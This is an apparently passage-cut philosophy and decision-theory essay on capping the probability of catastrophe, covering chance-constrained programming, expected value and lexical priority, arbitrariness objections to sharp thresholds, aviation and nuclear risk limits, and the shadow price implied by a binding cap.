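# The arbitrariness objection to sharp limits on the probability of catastrophe

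## What a catastrophe probability cap is, and why it is offered as a middle path

A catastrophe probability cap is a rule for choosing the option that does the most good while keeping the probability of catastrophe at or below a fixed number, the cap. The rule also defines what counts as a catastrophe, such as human extinction or an accident that kills more than a stated number of people.

Safety engineers have used limits of roughly this kind for decades. Moral philosophers are interested in the cap because it falls between two better-known ways of handling grave risks. One is to maximise expected value, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probability. The other is to give safety lexical priority, meaning that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh any reduction in safety. Many people find expected value too permissive about catastrophe and lexical priority too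 strict, and hope a cap will do better than either.

### The rule in symbols

Write X for the set of available options and x for any one of them. B(x) is the benefit of choosing x, in whatever unit suits the case: money, lives saved, hours of sleep. (Benefits are usually uncertain too, so B(x) is often itself an average.) The probability of catastrophe under option x is p(x), and c is the cap, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The rule is then:

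maximise B(x) over all x in X, subject to p(x) ≤ c.

Mathematicians call a requirement of the form p(x) ≤ c a chance constraint.

Suppose a traveller with a morning flight wants to sleep as late as possible but will not accept more than a 1 per cent chance of missing the plane. The chance is 0.1 per cent if the traveller leaves home at 5:00, 0.9 per cent at 5:40 and 1.2 per cent at 5:50, so the traveller leaves at 5:40. The ninefold increase in risk between 5:00 and 5:40 does not affect the choice, because both times are under the limit. The risk rises by only a third between 5:40 and 5:50, but that takes it over the limit, so the traveller rejects 5:50 however large its advantages.

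This form of constraint comes from the oil business. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) worked on scheduling the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Their client was Standard Oil of New Jersey. Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team had first modelled the problem as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst an opponent could do. This meant treating the weather as if it had a "clairvoyant malevolence", which it does not. The company also had a policy of supplying all demand, yet some winters would bring more demand than it could meet. This had already happened several times, and only extraordinary measures outside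 the company's control had relieved the shortage. The planners therefore needed a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", and a chance constraint provides one.

The method has since spread to finance, energy systems and supply chains. Li, Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach*, give the standard modern version, which is to minimise a cost f(x) subject to Pr{g(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α. The term ξ stands for everything uncertain, g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 means the outcome is acceptable, and α is the highest permitted probability of an unacceptable outcome. The cap is the case where the cost is negative benefit, the unacceptable outcome is catastrophe, and α equals c.

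Two features of this history matter for the philosophical use of the rule. First, the limit has always been chosen outside the mathematics. Charnes and colleagues introduce it as a "given, fixed real number" and Li and colleagues as a "prescribed" level, and the theory is about how to do best within it. Second, the rule was originally applied to a failure that others could repair. When Standard Oil ran short, help came from elsewhere, but there is nobody outside humanity to help if humanity goes extinct.

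### What goes wrong with expected value

To find the expected value of an option, take each outcome o that might follow, multiply its value v(o) by its probability given the option, and add up the results:

EV(x) = Σ Pr(o | x) · v(o).

The expected-value rule is to choose the option with the highest total value, where each possible outcome's value is weighted by its probability. Catastrophe is one of these outcomes, with a very low value and usually a small probability, so a large enough expected benefit from other outcomes can outweigh it.

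Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk this can justify. In the model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. If the value of consumption grows with its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same amount, the best policy is to run the AI for the equivalent of 40 years. Consumption then rises about 55-fold if humanity survives, and the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3.

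A more recent calculation, in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares never building superintelligence with launching it immediately. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 with the medicine it could bring. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, whenever p is below about 97 per cent. The calculation covers only people who already exist. An expected-value calculation that also counted all future generations would put far more weight on their loss and could easily favour not launching. Still, the example shows how high a risk the rule can permit when the potential benefit is large and the calculation is simple.

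The stronger complaint critics sometimes make, that under expected value a big enough benefit justifies any risk, is true only if benefits can grow without limit. On Jones's logarithmic scale they can. By the paper's figures, a roughly 400-fold rise in consumption would justify a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and larger rises would justify higher risks. But Jones also considers people for whom extra consumption loses its value faster, so that the value of a life has a ceiling. In one such case, extinction counts as 0, life today as 6, and life with infinite consumption as 7. The best policy is then to run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Even a single gamble for infinite consumption would be worth taking only if the risk p were below 1 in 7, because (1 − p) × 7 must exceed 6. A ceiling on value therefore limits the risks that expected value can justify, but perhaps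 not by enough, since plenty of people would think a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, or even a 4 per cent chance, far too high to accept for greater wealth.

### What goes wrong with absolute priority

John Rawls coined the term "lexical priority" in 1971 for a way of ordering competing principles of justice. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith illustrates it with a choice between killing one innocent person and giving mild headaches to some number of others. Someone who gives life lexical priority over avoiding headaches will choose the headaches, however many people would get them. Applied to catastrophe, lexical priority means that no amount of growth, comfort or convenience could compensate for the end of humanity.

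What lexical priority requires is clear enough when outcomes are certain, but much less clear when an option only *might* lead to the worse outcome. Giving catastrophe an infinite negative value and then maximising expected value does not work, as Smith shows with an example. A doctor has three drugs for a disease that kills if untreated. All three cure it, but each can cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 1 in 100 million. The doctor should obviously give the third. But if death counts as an infinite loss, any positive probability of it makes the expected value minus infinity, so all three drugs rank equally.

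*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) poses the question in general terms, as an agent's choice between two options. Option A will certainly produce a large amount of some lesser good but has a probability p of violating the higher concern. Option B does neither. Huemer thinks a believer in lexical priority can take one of three positions.

Under *zero risk tolerance* the agent must refuse A whenever p is above zero, however much good A would do. But hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. Huemer's example is an absolute duty to keep promises. Any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so every act would be wrong. A ban on every nonzero risk of extinction would be just as hard to obey, since some risk remains whatever people do, even if they do nothing. A weaker rule would require people to make the risk as small as possible and consider other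 goods only to break ties. Huemer considers a similar rule, that creating an artistic masterpiece takes priority over any amount of poverty relief. Almost anybody, given training and a salary, has some minute chance of producing one, so all charitable money would have to go to art and none to the poor. The same reasoning would commit every budget to reducing the risk of extinction.

At the other extreme, *maximal risk tolerance* lets the agent choose A whenever p is below 1, as long as A does enough good. Since practically nothing is certain in advance, the overriding concern would almost never outweigh the good an option could do, and there would be little point in having it.

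The remaining option is a *risk threshold*, a probability t strictly between 0 and 1. The agent must refuse A if p is above t, whatever the benefit, but may choose A if p is below t and the benefit is large enough. Criminal courts already use something similar. They could never convict anyone if they demanded absolute certainty of guilt, so they accept less, and will sooner or later punish an innocent person as a result. Huemer does not endorse the threshold either, because two acts that each fall below it can together exceed it. But on this analysis, a threshold is the only option for someone who wants the priority of safety to affect some decisions without dictating all of them.

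A catastrophe probability cap adds one rule to Huemer's threshold. Huemer leaves open how much benefit is enough when the risk is below t, whereas under a cap the agent picks the most beneficial option that qualifies. Safety therefore has lexical priority when the risk is above t, and benefit decides among the options below it. The cap is a middle path because it rules out the 1 in 3 gamble without forbidding ordinary acts such as getting out of bed.

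The compromise has a drawback, though any alternative would probably have one too. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome properties. "Reckless" theories favour risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. "Timid" theories favour giving up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A cap produces the timid pattern only at the limit itself, where an agent must turn down a benefit of any size if accepting it would raise the risk from just under c to just over.

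### Limits in other fields

Numerical limits on disaster are already familiar in aviation and nuclear power, though the units differ and are easy to confuse.

US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. "Catastrophic" covers failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The figure applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from dividing a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours by the roughly 100 failure conditions assumed to be capable of causing a fatal accident in a large aircraft.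 The limit is somewhat flexible, because a calculated probability up to three times higher can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion, and the circular does not have the force of law. Besides meeting the limit, the manufacturer must normally show that no single failure would be catastrophic.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two thresholds for an individual's annual risk of death. According to its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an edition now out for consultation, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers the upper threshold is 1 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the two public figures as "per plant-year", which would make them risks per year of a reactor's operation, but ONR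 applies them to a person. The difference is substantial. If 50,000 people each faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk, one would expect five deaths a year, but one could not tell from the individual risk alone whether those deaths would come singly or all at once.

ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 people or more. Its upper line for the total risk of such accidents at a site is 1 in 100,000 a year, and its lower line is 1 in 10 million. This measure is the closest of all these figures to a cap on catastrophe as philosophers discuss it, although 100 deaths is far from extinction. These lines are also flexible. The framework has no legal status of its own, and the legal duty is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. An existing plant can keep operating above an upper line for a time if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available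 in the short term.

Writers on AI governance have also proposed numerical caps for AI. The three objections to caps apply most strongly to the strict rule, p(x) ≤ c with no allowance for near misses. The placement objection is that nothing justifies choosing one number over a nearby one. The sharpness objection is that, wherever the line is, a small difference in probability should not completely change the verdict. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* calls this "normative arbitrariness" when discussing a related practice, ignoring very small probabilities. The hidden price objection is that whenever a cap is binding, so that loosening it slightly would allow more benefit, whoever chose the number has in effect set a rate for trading benefit against catastrophe risk without stating it.

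## The argument that a sharp line is arbitrary

Suppose a government has capped the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and must choose between two projects. Option A has a risk of 0.99 in 10,000 and would bring benefits worth 1 billion dollars. Option B has a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 and would bring benefits worth 90 billion. Only A is under the cap, so the government must choose it. The government gives up 89 billion dollars to avoid an extra 2-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which is 44,500 trillion dollars per catastrophe avoided. That figure is a minimum, because the cap would rule out B even if its benefits were worth 900 billion.

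If the catastrophe is human extinction, the figure comes to about 5.6 million dollars for each of 8 billion people, which is not an outlandish sum to put on a life. The problem is that the same government applies a far lower rate when it chooses between two projects that are both under the cap. Suppose one has a risk of 0.01 in 10,000, and the other has a risk of 0.99 in 10,000 but is worth one dollar more. The government chooses the riskier project, accepting a rise in risk 49 times larger than the one it has just refused. It does so at a rate of about 10,000 dollars per catastrophe, which is lower than the first rate by a factor of more than 4 trillion.

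Cases like this raise both the placement objection and the sharpness objection. The placement objection is that a cap of 1.02 in 10,000 would have let B through, and nothing about the projects shows that 1 is a better number than 1.02. The sharpness objection is that moving the line would not help, because anyone could then build the same pair of options at 1.01 and 1.03. Rethink Priorities makes the same distinction for the practice of treating very small probabilities as zero, calling the first objection "threshold arbitrariness" and the second "normative arbitrariness". The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, objecting to the cutoff's sharpness rather than its placement: "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point seems arbitrary".

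Answering one complaint may not answer the other. Even if someone proved that 1 in 10,000 was exactly the right number, the jump between A and B would still look strange. And if a rule let the verdict change gradually, someone would still have to say where the change begins.

A defender of the jump might point out that nature has discontinuities too, since matter behaves very differently at very small scales. Rethink Priorities replies that physicists can explain why matter behaves differently at the nanoscale and can give a reason for where that scale begins. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why benefits should count for everything when the probability of catastrophe is 0.99 in 10,000 and for nothing when it is 1.01 in 10,000.

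### Four claims that cannot all be true

The most thorough treatment of the placement objection is about killing rather than risk. In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) examined what philosophers now usually call threshold deontology. On this view, some acts, such as murder, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible once enough is at stake. In Ellis's example, terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. The murder is wrong if there is one hostage, but most people who hold the view will say it is permissible if there are 400, so the verdict must change at some number in between.

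Ellis argues that the view seems to involve four claims. They can be restated for risk by holding the benefit of an option fixed and letting its probability of catastrophe rise:

1. There is a probability c at which an acceptable risk becomes unacceptable.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way of specifying c.
3. At c, taking the risk stops being right and becomes wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

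Claims 1 to 3 together imply that the difference between right and wrong is arbitrary, which claim 4 denies. Ellis thinks claim 3 is undeniable, so a defender of the line has to give up one of the others. Someone could also accept all four claims and the contradiction between them, but Ellis points out that such a theory gives no guidance in the cases it was meant for.

Anyone who rejects claim 2 must give a reason for the number, and the usual reasons are unconvincing. A person who puts the cutoff at ten lives may say that ten deaths are much worse than two, but that shows only that the harm grows along the series. Similarly, 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times as high as 1 in a million, but that is no reason to set the limit there. Other people appeal to the judgement of a wise person who takes everything into account. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement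 has to be based on considerations and nobody has said what they are.

A more promising method is to work backwards from particular cases. Rethink Priorities reports that the philosopher Monton uses the St Petersburg game to do this for tiny probabilities. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Monton would pay 50 dollars to play. This amounts to ignoring everything after the fiftieth toss, so Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability must be around 1 in 2 quadrillion. An advocate of a cap could likewise ask which gambles with catastrophe seem acceptable and infer c from the answers.

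Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes a collective version, in which a society finds its thresholds by consulting people's moral intuitions and revises them as people reflect. Ellis had already imagined everybody agreeing on the number 50 without being able to say why, and thought this would be a bizarre mystery that told us nothing about moral theory. Cook replies that it would tell us a great deal about how people weigh the two kinds of consideration. Cook is right that the agreement would be evidence of what people think, but it would not give them a reason for thinking it, which is what an answer to the placement objection requires. Cook also leaves out people with strongly absolutist or strongly consequentialist intuitions, because Cook thinks they depart from common sense. This would be awkward for a cap, since its appeal is that it offers a compromise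 between those two groups.

Ellis has a deeper reason for expecting that no justification will be found. In threshold deontology, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, whereas the lives saved are consequences, and we have no way to determine how much of one equals how much of the other. Ellis contrasts this with speed limits, whose aim can guide decisions about exceptions. The argument applies only partly to caps. Catastrophe and benefit are both consequences, and often both are measured in lives, so someone could in principle derive a limit by weighing them against each other. But if 1 in 10,000 is the most risk worth running for 1 billion dollars, then presumably a little more is worth running for 90 billion. A limit justified this way would therefore vary with the benefit, whereas a cap is the same number whatever the benefit.

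Perhaps claim 4 is false, and the difference between right and wrong can be arbitrary. Ellis thinks that threshold deontology cannot allow this, because it holds that the act becomes right when the consequences of refraining are *sufficiently* bad, and "sufficiently" implies that there is a reason for the change at that point. But Ellis ends by recommending a different theory that does allow it, one that models moral requirements on the law. Legislators can find a range that their aims justify and then pick a point inside it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* uses the voting age as an example. Three is plainly too young and thirty too old, and argument might narrow the range to between 16 and 21, but somebody then has to pick an age within it.

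This is probably the best reply available to a defender of caps. If there is a good argument for the range, the choice of an exact number within it matters little. But that is a serious condition, because two people who agree that the cap should be "somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million" could still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much risk to allow.

### Vague lines and hidden lines

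According to Ellis, the most popular response is to give up claim 1 and say there is no exact point. A man who gains hairs one at a time eventually stops being bald, but no single hair ends his baldness. Similarly, options might become less and less acceptable as their risk rises, without any one of them being the last acceptable option.

Ellis grants that this may be coherent and that it removes the precise cutoff, so it partly answers the sharpness objection. But it does not explain why the change happens where it does. Someone who says that the verdict changes roughly between 50 and 60 lives has as much explaining to do as someone who says that it changes at 57. Ellis thinks the comparison with colour fails here. The way people use the words "red" and "orange" settles roughly where one colour shades into the other, but common usage cannot settle a moral question, because a person must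 be able to ask whether the whole group's morality is mistaken.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* goes further and doubts that vagueness solves even the problem of sharpness. The paper is about which beings matter morally and how much, but its argument has the same structure. It calls a threshold arbitrary if its level lacks sufficient justification, and vague if, for some cases, no fact, known or unknown, settles which side they fall on. A vague threshold still has edges, because otherwise the vague zone would cover the whole scale. Suppose the cap is vague between 0.5 and 2 in 10,000. Then an option at 0.49 is clearly acceptable and an option at 0.51 is not clearly acceptable, and the critic can ask the same questions about those two options as about A and B.

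The paper adds that vagueness is tolerable only when little depends on it. "You can play outside until it gets dark" is a good rule for a child, but a great deal depends on a limit on catastrophe. For moral status, the paper proposes keeping thresholds, admitting that they are arbitrary, and allowing only a moderate change at the threshold, with big differences reserved for beings that are far apart on the scale. Under a strict cap, by contrast, the whole verdict changes at the line, and distance from the line makes no difference.

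The right number might exist without anyone knowing it. Ellis treats this as another way of rejecting claim 2, and compares it with a view about abortion. Some people believe that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment, perhaps because God makes it one. Ellis thinks they are wrong but can see what the hidden fact is supposed to be. In the hostage case, it is hard to imagine what anyone could still discover, because we already know what is bad about 26 deaths and about 27. Risk looks similar. We usually have a lot to learn about how dangerous a project is, but learning it would tell us about p(x), the project's risk, and not about c. Even if scientists knew the exact background risk of extinction from asteroids and volcanoes, anyone using it as a benchmark would have to explain why people may add that much risk but not one and a half times as much.

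Ignorance does help justify the related practice of rounding small probabilities down to zero. Rethink Priorities suggests putting the cutoff where the evidence becomes too coarse to tell one small probability from another. This gives the cutoff a rationale, though deciding how coarse is too coarse is still somewhat arbitrary. The same rationale doesn't work for a cap, which is meant to stop people from running risks that are too large, because the point where a risk becomes too large is not the point where the evidence becomes too coarse. If anything, coarse evidence counts against a strict cap. When the evidence cannot distinguish a risk of 0.99 in 10,000 from one of 1.01 in 10,000, that is a reason not to allow one and forbid the other.

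### Alexander's hostages and Moore's reply

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander made the best-known attack on thresholds in ethics. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) criticizes Michael Moore's view that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others but may do so to save a large enough number. Alexander's cases, which Cook sets out and answers, show how odd the implications of this view become near the threshold.

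A rule might permit torturing an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in several places, and the police begin to torture the terrorist's innocent mother. The terrorist gives way a little and reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police must stop, and they seem to have tortured someone to save one life. In another case, there are 99 hostages from the start. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, which raises the number of people in danger to 100. They may then torture the mother. The terrorist talks, and everybody survives, including the man in the wheelchair, who might otherwise have been injured in the explosion.

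In the first case, Cook says the police should carry on, because the fact that the torture will save all 100 hostages justifies it from start to finish. Cook accepts the unwelcome implication that if the terrorist stops talking after fifty hostages, the torture was never permissible. In the wheelchair case, Cook says the luring was wrong because the police used the man as a means of making the torture permissible.

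The cases work because a tiny change in the facts near the line has an enormous effect on what people may do, and neither answer changes that. Caps have the same feature in a less shocking form. The developers of option B can gain the whole project, worth 90 billion dollars, by reducing its risk by 1 in a million. The cap then gives them no reason to reduce the risk any further.

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added to a theory in desperation to escape counterexamples. Moore replies that this depends on why the duty not to harm prevails in ordinary cases. If it prevails because it is the more stringent of two competing obligations, the same principle explains why it loses when far more is at stake and the obligation to prevent disaster has become the more stringent one. On this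 account the threshold is the point where the two obligations are equally stringent, so the theory needs no extra rule. Moore acknowledges that stringency still has to be explained without assuming the answer.

If that can be done, it is a good reply for threshold deontology, but it does much less to defend a cap. The point at which two obligations balance shifts when one of them becomes weightier, so Moore's reasoning supports a limit that rises with the benefit on offer.

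### The missing point of indifference

Decision theorists have a precise way of stating what is abrupt about a cap. Take three outcomes: a great one G, a modest one M and a disaster D, with G better than M and M better than D. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory, in the form used by Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, requires that there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

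M ~ [G, p, D].

The right-hand side is a gamble that gives G with probability p and D otherwise, and ~ means that the agent is indifferent between the two sides. In other words, as the probability of disaster rises from zero towards one, the gamble must at some point be exactly as good as having M for sure.

A cap breaks this axiom. Let M be a certain benefit of 1 billion dollars, G a benefit of 90 billion, and D a catastrophe with no benefit. While the chance of D is 1 in 10,000 or less, the gamble between G and D is under the cap and its average benefit is at least 89.99 billion, so the agent strongly favours it. If the chance is any higher, the agent must take M. The preference flips, and there is no chance of disaster at which the agent is indifferent. The same happens under any cap c for which (1 − c) times the benefit of G is greater than the benefit of M. With a cap of 1 in 10,000,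 G needs to be only slightly more than 0.01 per cent better than M.

Violating the continuity axiom is not necessarily a mistake, and many people find it hard to accept when disasters are possible. Someone with a very high income might refuse any gamble that offers an extra dollar a year but risks a lifetime of earning nothing, however small the risk. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, also violates continuity. People do cross a road to pick up a five-pound note, at some small risk of being killed, but Stefánsson notes that this does not show it would be irrational to refuse.

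Stefánsson then shows how difficult it is to reject continuity only for catastrophes. Suppose all outcomes are ranked from worst to best in very small steps, and an agent accepts continuity for any three neighbouring outcomes. Suppose the agent also accepts that, in a gamble, a higher chance of the good prize can always make up for a bad prize that is one step worse. If the bad prize is repeatedly replaced with the next one down, the agent ends up indifferent between a fantastic outcome for certain and a gamble between a very slight improvement on it and the worst outcome there is. To block this result while keeping the small trades elsewhere, the agent must refuse such trades once the bad prize counts as catastrophic. That requires a border between catastrophic and other outcomes. Stefánsson allows the border to be fuzzy, but a critic could still ask why it lies where it does.

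Sympathy with people who reject continuity gives little support to caps in any case. Stefánsson suggests that even they might accept a point of indifference when the possible improvement is large enough, and finds it too extreme to say that no improvement could justify any chance of catastrophe. Under a cap, by contrast, there is a point of indifference only when the improvement is small enough. In the example above, there is one below the cap if G is better than M by less than 0.01 per cent, but none if G is ninety times better.

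### The same trouble in safety engineering

Engineers have also debated fixed limits on risk, which they call risk acceptance criteria. Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, showed that using such criteria can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory (roughly, that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them). The criteria can also conflict, though less severely, with rank-dependent utility theory, by violating its weaker version of the axiom. This second result matters more for caps because rank-dependent theory lets people give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would warrant, and so might have been expected to allow a strict limit.

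*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012), a later article by the same two authors, examines who chooses the number. Norwegian petroleum regulations require the operator of an installation to formulate criteria for major accidents. People then treat the criteria as absolute, so an operator who fails to meet them has to take measures. The placement objection has a practical consequence here, because if a wide range of numbers is equally defensible, an operator can pick the one that is cheapest to meet.

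The other main criticism concerns FN-lines, which limit the frequency of accidents according to how many people they kill. An FN-curve shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, for each value of N. A regulator draws a line on the same graph, and a system is tolerable if no part of its curve rises above the line. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that this method is inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions.

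Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the proof of inconsistency with the line F = 1/N, which is far too lenient for real use but makes the arithmetic easy. One system has an accident with 10 deaths every ten years on average, and another has an accident with 100 deaths every hundred years. Each touches the line and is just tolerable. If the two are treated as a single system and the allowance is doubled, the line becomes 2/N. Accidents with at least 10 deaths happen 0.11 times a year and the limit is 0.2, so the combined system reaches only 55 per cent of the limit. If the regulator leaves the line at 1/N, the limit is 0.1 and the combined system exceeds it. The accidents are the same in both cases, but neither line makes the combined system just tolerable. This is because the result depends only on the point where a system's curve is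 highest relative to the line, and that point is different for the two systems.

Judging a system by a single point also leads to unreasonable conclusions. Under the line F = 1/N, a system that follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths passes, although it kills about 7.5 people a year on average, while a system with 0.11 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, fails, although it kills only 1.1 people a year on average.

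A cap with one definition of catastrophe is like a single point on an FN-line. At a single point, the frequencies of two systems add up, so the inconsistency does not arise if their allowances add up too. The complaint about ignored information does carry over to a cap, because neither the 89 billion dollars nor the closeness of the two risks affects the choice between A and B.

### Whether expected value needs an arbitrary number too

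Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the suitably weighted average harm from accidents, which is a form of expected value. But calculating expected value also requires a number, V, for how bad a catastrophe would be in dollars. The rule favours B over A if $89 billion is more than 2 in a million times V, that is, if V is below $44,500 trillion. The government should therefore choose B if V is $44,000 trillion and A if V is $45,000 trillion. Nobody can show that one of these values is right and the other wrong, so the placement objection seems to apply here too.

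Considerations such as how many people would die and what they would lose bear on V, but they do not settle very much. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, at 5 million dollars each, V is 40,000 trillion and B is better. At 6 million each, V is 48,000 trillion and A is better. If future generations count as well, V could be thousands of times greater. Ellis thought consequentialism was more likely than absolutism to avoid the four-claim problem, but also doubted whether the measurements consequentialism relies on are clearly coherent, and V is a good example of why.

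Expected value avoids the sharpness objection. The recommended option changes where the two options are equally good, so a small mistake about V can cause only a small loss. Suppose V is really 45,000 trillion but the government uses 44,000 trillion. The government then wrongly chooses B, which is worse than A by the equivalent of 1 billion dollars. By contrast, moving the cap from 1 to 1.02 in 10,000 changes the benefit by 89 billion.

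Under expected value, the highest extra risk worth accepting for a benefit is that benefit divided by V, the loss from a catastrophe. A government that sets V a thousand times too low will therefore accept a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe for a benefit that justifies only a 1 in 10,000 risk. Critics who object to caps because nobody can justify the number face the same problem with V, whose plausible values vary at least as widely as those for a cap.

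## How a binding cap implies a price for catastrophe risk

Anyone who knows the two options can work out what avoiding a catastrophe is worth to the government that rejects option B, even if the government has never said. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, made the same kind of inference in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988). Some regulators at the time put an explicit dollar figure on a life saved, and others avoided doing so. ACUS observed that those without a figure still had an implicit one, which an outsider could find by comparing a regulation's cost with the number of lives it would save.

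Inferring the price takes only division when there are two options. When the options form a continuous range, it takes some basic calculus and gives a single exchange rate at the cap.

### An invented example

Suppose a government is planning a programme of new technology and can choose how much catastrophe risk to run. Write b(p) for the best benefit available at risk p, meaning the largest benefit that any option with that risk would bring. In this example, which is invented,

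b(p) = $100 billion × √(p / 0.0001).

Since the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, this is the same as $10 trillion × √p. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the benefit is $100 billion. To double the benefit, the government must accept four times the risk, so each further unit of risk adds less benefit than the one before (the function is concave). This assumption is reasonable if the programme consists of many separate projects, because the government would start with those that offer the most benefit for their risk.

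### The Lagrangian and its conditions

The cap tells the government to maximise B(x) subject to p(x) ≤ c. The standard method combines the benefit and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = B(x) − λ(p(x) − c).

The Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), is a penalty on risk. An option loses λ for every unit of probability above the cap and gains λ for every unit below it. The aim is to find a λ for which the best option under the cap also has the highest L.

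Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list the conditions that the best option and the right charge must satisfy together. For a single cap and smooth functions, they are:

1. p(x) ≤ c. The option respects the cap.
2. λ ≥ 0. The charge is never a subsidy for risk.
3. λ(p(x) − c) = 0. Either the option uses up the whole cap, or the charge is zero.
4. B′(x) = λp′(x). A small change in the option that adds some risk adds λ times as much benefit.

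The third condition covers caps that do not bind. Suppose the programme's benefits stopped growing at a risk of 2 in 10,000, where they are worth 141 billion dollars. Under a cap of 1 in 1,000, the government would stop at 2 in 10,000 anyway, and loosening the cap would gain it nothing, so λ is zero. The hidden price objection therefore fails against a cap that does not bind, at least as a way of discovering what the cap's author thinks a catastrophe is worth. But such a cap also has no effect on the government's choice, which is the same as it would be if the government did not mind catastrophes at all.

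In the original example the benefits never stop growing. The government is choosing the level of risk directly, so the Lagrangian is $10 trillion × √p − λ(p − c). Its derivative with respect to p is zero when

λ = $5 trillion / √p.

The right-hand side is positive at every level of risk, so λ cannot be zero. By the third condition, p = c, which means the government uses its whole allowance of risk. λ is therefore 5 trillion dollars divided by √c, or 500 trillion dollars for a cap of 1 in 10,000.

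### Why the multiplier is a price

So far λ is only a number that makes the method work. To see why it is also a price, ask how much the government would gain if someone loosened the cap slightly. Write x*(c) for the best option under a cap of c, so that the benefit it brings is b(c) = B(x*(c)). By the chain rule,

db/dc = B′(x*) · dx*/dc.

The fourth condition allows us to replace B′(x*) with λp′(x*):

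db/dc = λ · p′(x*) · dx*/dc.

The product of the last two factors is the rate at which the risk of the chosen option rises as the cap rises. Because the cap binds, that risk equals the cap, so the rate is 1 and db/dc = λ. The multiplier λ is therefore the extra benefit per unit of extra permitted risk, which economists call the shadow price.

The shadow price here is measured in dollars per unit of probability, or dollars per catastrophe, since a probability of 1 is a certain catastrophe. Queen Mary University of London's *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explains the name using a firm with a limited stock of raw material. The shadow price is what the firm would pay for one more unit, because that is how much profit the unit would add. Permitted risk under a cap corresponds to the firm's raw material.

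The proof above follows the University of Toronto's *Optimization with an equality constraint*, which illustrates the shadow price with a firm that is legally required to use equal quantities of two inputs. An inspector offers to overlook a small violation in return for a bribe, and the most the firm would pay is about λ times the size of the violation. In our example, raising the government's cap from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000 would add a risk of 1 in a million. Multiplying that by the shadow price gives an estimated gain of 500 million dollars, compared with an exact gain of 499 million.

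The price is accurate only for small changes like this one. At p = 1, a certain catastrophe, the formula for b(p) gives 10 trillion dollars, far less than the 500 trillion that the shadow price implies. Even doubling the cap to 2 in 10,000 would bring 41 billion dollars rather than the implied 50 billion, while halving it would cost 29 billion rather than 25 billion. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that in problems of this type the shadow price never understates the gain from loosening a limit and never overstates the loss from tightening it.

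### Replacing the cap with the price

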